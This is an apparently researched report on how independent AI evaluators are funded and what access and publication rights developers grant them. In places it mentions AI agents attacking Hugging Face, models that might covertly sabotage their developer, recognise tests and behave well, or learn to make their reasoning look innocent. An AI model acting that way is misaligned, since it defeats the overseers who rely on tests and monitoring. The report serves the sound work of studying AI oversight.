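Arthur Andersen's audit of the American energy company Enron is the best-known audit failure. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, and that it ignored signs of fraud. An auditor that sells other services to its client can lose that income as well as the audit fee. Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world, and its size did not prevent the failure.

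Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence. Companies that issue debt usually pay for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. This fits the results from Gujarat and suggests that the amount of money matters as well as its source, although the comparison wasn't an experiment.

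Governments have mostly responded to these scandals by supervising auditors while still letting companies hire their own. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who can perform audits and can investigate and fine auditors. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited company did not directly hire its auditor, so a funder who wants AI auditing to work differently is unlikely to find a model in an established industry.

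Other things besides money can bias an auditor. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. This is a particular risk for embedded evaluators, who share offices and talk daily with the staff they assess. The Gujarat results show that better incentives can still reduce bias considerably, but the auditors there spent about three days a year at each plant, far less contact than embedded evaluators have with developers.

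### Who pays for AI evaluations now

Developers publish a *system card* with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what they found. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation in 75 of these cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outside organisations ran the other 166 or so. The same few outside groups appear in several developers' cards, and in some cases the developer whose model they helped evaluate also funded them.

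A small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provide most of the outside groups' funding. In the mapping, this concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce. The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, and its count of evaluations does not show how thorough each one was or whether it affected a release.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests for models, shows how concentrated funding can be. Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the roughly $50 million in donations with stated amounts on Epoch AI's *Funders* page. The page leaves out donations under $70,000, but these are unlikely to change that share much. Epoch also earns money from contracts with companies and governments.

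The field has not settled who should pay auditors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). The main candidates are developers, philanthropists, a pooled industry fund, insurers and governments.

### Developers

Developers have the most money, and they create the risk that auditors examine. If they pay, donors don't have to subsidise some of the richest companies in the world, and the money for audits can grow with the industry. Tarantola reports in *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* that in 2024 Anthropic was already offering to pay outsiders to build difficult new tests.

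In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the evaluator Apollo Research says it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become a well-established industry. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

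These rules deal with several of the problems in Gujarat and at Enron. A fair price lets the evaluator afford to do the work, and the ban on other grants and investments limits how much a client can offer. But the client can still hire someone else next time, which in Gujarat allowed plants to shop around for a friendly report.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the same problem on a much larger scale. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that each company committed at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it would fund the work directly because it was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from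 "pooled or government sources".

The two companies also do other business together. Anthropic's announcement of an earlier deal describes an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and quotes Accenture's chief executive looking forward to putting Claude to work for the firm's clients. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about embedded evaluators. AFP reports that they wanted evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the leading AI companies, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet.

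In the arrangement's favour, Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing this one more easily than a small evaluator could. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. If one is too lenient, another may notice. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has also set its own test of independence, under which evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture passes depends on how much the contract and the wider partnership matter to it, which an outsider can't judge without the figures.

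The researchers' letter also asked that no payment depend on the findings. A flat fee would satisfy that condition, so the letter's minimum standard allows a developer to choose its evaluator, pay a flat fee and decline to renew the contract after a critical report.

### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

A payment can damage trust even if nobody shows that it changed a result. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test AI models. Epoch did not mention the funding when it introduced the benchmark in November 2024. It became public in December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its new o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions.

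Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. The dispute did not establish that OpenAI had broken this promise. But readers had seen an impressive score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see many of the answers, so they had no reason to treat the score with extra caution.

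Epoch AI now lists its work for OpenAI and promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. For each project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It has also continued to work with OpenAI, including on an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026. A benchmark is much narrower than an audit, but the episode shows why an auditor should refuse any contract that requires it to hide its client, and why it should disclose who had access to the test materials as well as who paid.

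### Philanthropists

A donor can pay an evaluator without involving the developer, so a critical report does not put the evaluator's income at risk in the same way. METR, which refuses money from AI companies, is the main example. Its recent $71 million in commitments shows that donations can support a substantial organisation. The supporters METR lists include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

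METR still relies on developers for free access to their models, which it described as a conflicting incentive in an earlier appeal for donations. Donors could remove part of the conflict by paying the normal price for METR's use of public models. They cannot buy access to unreleased models, so METR would still depend on developers to some extent.

Donations are also less predictable than fees. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay about the field's funding, cites tax filings showing that the nonprofit Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop probably exaggerates the problem, since charities often record a multi-year grant all at once, and Redwood kept working from its reserves. But a nonprofit with one or two large supporters can't safely plan for years of auditing. Koivula and Tlaie argued in 2025 that philanthropy was too unpredictable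 and too small to support the whole field. METR's recent fundraising weakens their argument about size more than the one about predictability.

An evaluator can come to depend on its donors just as it might on a client. If one foundation provides most of the budget, the evaluator's staff may avoid projects the foundation dislikes. Even a foundation that cares a great deal about accuracy may have strong opinions about which risks matter.

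### When donors have ties to a developer

A donor who owns shares in a developer and funds its evaluator has a more direct conflict of interest. A harsh report could lower the value of the shares, and the evaluator's staff may know this even if the donor never mentions it.

Public disclosures show that the same people have invested in developers and funded evaluators. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, and listed Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among the others. Moskovitz's fortune is the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. Epoch AI lists a $600,000 donation from Tallinn in 2025, and METR lists Schmidt Sciences, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, as a funder. The Anthropic announcement does not show what these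 investors own today. A donor who has since sold the shares or given them to a charity would have less, or nothing, to gain from a favourable report.

Personal relationships can matter too. When Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario was then a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky has since joined the company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* criticises how close these relationships are but finds no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic influenced the foundation's grants.

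These links have become a political issue. According to AFP, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses concerns about direct payment but not about ties to investors.

The ban on employees' donations in METR's *Why donate?* is stricter than its earlier rule, which allowed gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR also promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies. Having many donors is a further safeguard, since METR could lose any one of them and continue to operate. The ban does not by itself cover outside shareholders,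 so a funder who holds shares in a developer should tell the evaluator before giving.

Evaluators can create the same conflict through their own investments. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, because it expects the gains to give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research group, but an auditor would be harder to trust if its investments rose with the value of the companies it audits.

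### A pooled industry fund

A pooled fund would take money from developers without letting each one hire its own auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated that this would raise $10 million to $50 million per company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion each. Even $10 million would pay for several audits at the second of the four assurance levels.

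The fund would choose and pay the assessors, set minimum qualifications for them, and move them to a different company after a fixed period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

Of the five options, a pooled fund is the closest to the Gujarat design, because it separates both payment and selection from the company under audit. It could draw on large, willing contributors, and Anthropic has said that it favours pooled funding in the long term. The main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. If the fund's assessors embarrassed a large contributor, that company could reduce its payment or leave. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but the Forum is the developers' own industry body. Binding multi-year pledges would help, as would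 a board without a developer majority.

A pool also does not solve the shortage of auditors. If only three organisations can do the work and all of them depend on the fund for their income, its managers will have great power over what the auditors examine.

### Insurers

An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know how likely those losses are, so it has a reason to pay for an honest audit. In an early example that Koivula and Tlaie recount, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

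If an insurer charged less to companies that passed a credible audit, developers would have a financial reason to take the findings seriously. Insurers could learn from experience with boilers, which failed often and one at a time, but Koivula and Tlaie warn that the largest AI risks are global and could affect many people at once, which makes them difficult to insure. Insurers are also interested only in losses they would have to pay for, so they have little reason to pay someone to look for harms the law doesn't hold the developer responsible for, or for damage far beyond the policy's limit. Koivula and Tlaie therefore consider strong liability laws necessary, and some proposals would make insurance compulsory.

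### Governments

A government can pay for audits out of taxes, choose the auditor and, if it passes the necessary laws, punish a developer that refuses to take part. No other payer can do all three. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares four approaches. In three of them, the government employs its own testers, hires contractors or gives grants to independent groups. The fourth leaves the work to AI companies, and the paper identifies conflicts of interest as a key problem when they assess their own models.

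Government money has its own risks. A government may want its country's AI companies to grow quickly, or may buy their products. It can also lose interest. President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, and an evaluator that relied on his administration for money might hesitate to publish evidence that self-policing had failed. Funding the same evaluator from several governments, or from a mixture of public and private money, would reduce this risk.

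Official involvement does not guarantee good audits either. Gujarat's old system had a court order, licensed auditors and severe penalties on paper, but it still produced false reports for years because the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

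## Getting access and the right to publish

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on that developer for access, and the developer can attach conditions to the access that influence the report as much as a fee can. A donor who pays for an audit therefore needs to read the access contract as well as the budget.

METR's independent funding did not at first get it access to the companies. AI Lab Watch's May 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* says that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Government backing does not guarantee access either. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI safety institute for testing. The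 same week, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, apparently METR. Developers have some power over examiners because they can choose which ones to admit.

### The terms to settle

Six questions decide how much an outside examination is worth:

- Who sets the questions? A developer can agree to an investigation of one incident and exclude the events that led up to it.
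- Which systems and staff can the evaluator reach? Someone who reads only the documents a developer selects will not find the ones it left out.
- How long does the evaluator have, and can it come back? Gaps in the evidence often become visible only once the analysis has begun.
- Who may redact, and on what grounds? A *redaction right* is a developer's contractual power to remove passages from an outside report before publication. A right to remove customer data is much narrower than a right to remove anything the public doesn't already know.
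- May the evaluator disclose the redactions? If it can't, readers have no way to tell a complete report from one that has lost its main evidence.
- Who can end the arrangement? If a developer can stop at any time, or let a short pilot lapse, the evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard set of terms called AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, have begun to use. A funder could make such terms a condition of a grant. METR also now opens its reports with a statement about redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

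### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, on contract with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in unusual detail. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. That sum would pay for an entire audit at the lowest assurance level, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates.

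OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The researchers could therefore describe the attack but not assess how well OpenAI had responded to it.

The original plan allowed two days on the premises. In their first report, the researchers questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and the company invited them back for two more days. They noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the public would have received a report based on worse evidence. Even six days was short, because the researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, or roughly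 70 per person per day on site. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The researchers' private report to the company contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. In response to OpenAI's comments, they also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the report. Changing emphasis and tone goes beyond correcting errors, although the researchers stood by their conclusions.

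METR and Redwood were working at OpenAI on a second project that summer under tighter publication terms. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from that summary. The two publications deserved different degrees of trust, which a reader could not tell just from knowing that METR had examined OpenAI.

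### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX quickly agreed, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. The first step in Amodei's plan was embedded evaluators who would be free to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

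Six days later researchers responded with their open letter on embedded evaluators, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Besides limits on payment and other business, the signatories asked for:

- access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties
- private conversations with staff, and direct contact with the company's board
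- several evaluators at each company, who may say publicly where they disagree
- a time-limited redaction process that protects only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in late September. Its signatories promise to work with outside evaluators, but the one-page document doesn't specify how to carry out the evaluations. NPR lists Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia among the signatories, along with the three best-known developers. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

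By one account, the developers offered evaluators less in private negotiations than they had promised in public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relies on two unnamed people, reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks had apparently softened. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers most of what an evaluator learns inside the company, such a clause can work much like a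 veto.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it sorts evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

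METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Reuters reports that six of its staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (the detailed design of their networks). According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when they really matter to a risk, after internal approval.

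SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Starting a new evaluator on a small task is reasonable, since the company needs to learn whether the evaluator can keep secrets. But the evaluator then has reason to be agreeable, because it needs approval for its first report and hopes for promotion afterwards.

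METR published the first results on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The right to publish was therefore strong enough for METR to release a conclusion that was uncomfortable for Anthropic.

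The supporting evidence was harder to publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR disclosed in it that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to report the redactions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

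METR described Anthropic's right to require redactions in that assessment as covering "any non-public information", but Anthropic had announced in October that it could require only narrowly defined redactions. These descriptions conflict unless METR worked under different terms from those Anthropic announced. A funder should ask to see the redaction clause.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. Depending on the task, the assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models.

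Each assessor has its own job, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.
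- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as the company intends. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two plan a further eight weeks or so in early 2027, with broader access.
- Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings.

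Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire's role looks more like contract research than oversight. None of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, a central question for an audit. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had skipped a test, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI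 to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is useful, but an engineer who knows that her employer will see Apollo's question may never mention the test.

The table compares the three arrangements with the fullest published terms.

| Term | Hugging Face inquiry | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Three researchers, six days | Six staff, from October 2026 | Six staff, four months |
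| Scope | One incident, within dates OpenAI set | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about covert misbehaviour |
| Systems | Transcripts and agents' messages that OpenAI supplied | Close to those of internal risk teams, without architecture or customer data | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Staff | OpenAI staff who answered questions | Employees encouraged to share information | Pre-approved employees |
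| Redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, according to Anthropic | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Disclosure of redactions | Yes, in language agreed with OpenAI | Yes, with a right to object publicly | Yes, with an explanation of their effect |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the open letter's conditions. OpenAI's agreements fall well short of them on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the radio network that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which gives the magazine a reason to be harsh, but the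 former OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak also accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about a week before they went public on 8 October 2026. OpenAI and the researchers give very different reasons for the dismissals.

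The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Korbak's and Balesni's accounts of their firing. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the industry was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied.

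In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. OpenAI had been writing its rules for the inquiry while it was under way, and Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Wang's case instead involved an executive's email, which she could access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, and accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she said she reported within minutes.

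OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It did not describe the violations, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own account.

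The dismissals can affect future audits whichever version is true. Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, especially after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule would also have helped OpenAI, which could have cited any clause the researchers had broken. An evaluator negotiating access could ask for such a rule and a promise that the company will not punish staff who follow it.

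### Why developers limit access, and what could replace the limits

Some of the secrecy protects the public, because some of what evaluators see could help malicious people. Requiring evaluators to work on site and use company devices makes theft harder and is mostly an inconvenience for them. Escorts are a bigger problem because they interfere with the private interviews that METR has asked developers to allow.

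Trade secrets are a harder problem because the same facts may be commercially valuable and relevant to safety. If a new training method makes a model more capable and harder to monitor, an evaluator needs to describe a method that competitors would like to copy. Developers may also overstate the danger of disclosure, particularly when they are preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI are. Narrow redaction categories and a right to object publicly put some pressure on a company to redact honestly, but they don't restore the evidence that was removed, as METR's November assessment showed. An unredacted report to the board, which the open letter's signatories want, would at least give that evidence to people with the power to act.

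Developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. The concern is reasonable, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters describes proposals to have company staff observe the evaluators and to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban seems workable for individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, developers would soon run out of evaluators in a field of a few dozen groups, and each group would depend on a single company for all its access.

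At Anthropic, by contrast, Clubic reports that the embedded METR team works under binding confidentiality agreements and is kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This lets METR keep several clients, but the team cannot ask colleagues whether they have seen a similar worrying result at another company. These precautions also weaken Anthropic's case for withholding the architecture, which it justifies by the risk that evaluators who work for other companies will leak it.

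Technology may eventually resolve part of the dispute. Developers want to keep their models private, and evaluators want to keep their test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly, and explores cryptography and specialised hardware as possible solutions. In principle, a secure system could run the test and release only the score.

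Demonstrations so far have been modest. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The partners used GPT-2, a small 2019 model, in place of an advanced one, and five rows of a science dataset in place of a secret biosecurity test. In later work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the partners published the method but no score. A funder could usefully pay for larger trials. Even a perfect version would protect only tests. An evaluator who needs to read messages or interview engineers would still have to negotiate for that access.

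### Better informed, or easier to capture?

An evaluator inside a company can learn things a visitor would not. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. The Hugging Face inquiry supports this argument, since the researchers needed three visits to get reasonably complete data, and someone who already knew the company's systems might have asked for it on the first day.

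Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that METR is at Anthropic by Anthropic's invitation, while a bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't ask for a friendlier one or end the visit.

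In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate. By contrast, he expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. An evaluator needs enough staff to use wide access, and a funder can help pay for them without the developer's agreement. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

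Wijk and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that access can influence an auditor. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, they explained that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Although OpenAI was not paying them, they felt pressure because they wanted to be invited back and sincerely believed that future invitations would be good for safety.

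Wijk and colleagues stood by their substantive conclusions and were open about the pressure, so readers can take it into account. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is further evidence that access doesn't have to silence an evaluator. But a few weeks inside a company is a poor test of capture, which usually develops slowly as people become friends and start to see problems as their hosts do.

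An AI evaluator could slow that process by limiting how long its staff stay at one company, as Gujarat did with its auditors, although new staff would need time to learn how the company works. Having several evaluators at the same company would also help. A donor can add some protection by guaranteeing an evaluator's budget for several years, so that the evaluator can keep its staff if it loses access after a harsh report.

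Evaluators may also have career or financial ties to developers. Koivula and Tlaie warn that an assessor may go easy on a company where she hopes to work, and that one who comes from a developer may still own its shares. People already move between the two kinds of organization. Balesni helped found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. A former evaluator doesn't necessarily become the company's defender, since OpenAI reportedly complained that Balesni talked too much to outside safety groups. A waiting period before an evaluator can join a company she has examined would reduce the conflict of interest, but would make it harder to recruit people with the necessary skills, who are already scarce.

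## Whether audits have changed what developers do

The smallest response a developer can make to an outside review is to correct its own report. Responses that matter more for safety are fixing a flaw the reviewers found, changing routine practices, and delaying or cancelling a release. The public record up to late 2026 contains many corrections, some fixes, and a few changes in practice that reviewers may have influenced. It contains no clear case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of an outside finding.

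Most of this evidence comes from METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, because METR publishes its objections individually and often reports what the company did about them. Both companies volunteered for the reviews, so they were probably more receptive than a company that had no choice.

### Corrected reports

Anthropic published its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding weaknesses in the company's code. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations it might later take on, and published METR's review alongside it.

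METR spent about two months questioning drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier version of the review contained 6 significant objections and 17 minor ones, while the final version contained 3 and 9. METR called an objection significant if it added real uncertainty to a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

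One of Anthropic's corrections concerned its training. Developers read a model's written reasoning to look for signs of misbehaviour, which works only if training has not taught the model to make its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's question was useful even if the first answer was an honest mistake. This is one of the clearest effects on record because Anthropic looked again in response to that question.

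The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR received Anthropic's report on 11 February 2026 and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists 2 significant and 6 minor objections that METR dropped because of the revisions. For instance, Anthropic had argued mainly that reinforcement learning was unlikely to give the model dangerous goals, and METR had objected that other stages of training could also produce them.

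Two larger objections remained. The model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic had also relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model's abilities were limited. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

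METR's March review accepted that all five survey participants had changed their answers. Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reported that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from Anthropic during a second review that also relied on the survey, so revisiting the same evidence exposed a mistake the first review had missed. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary.

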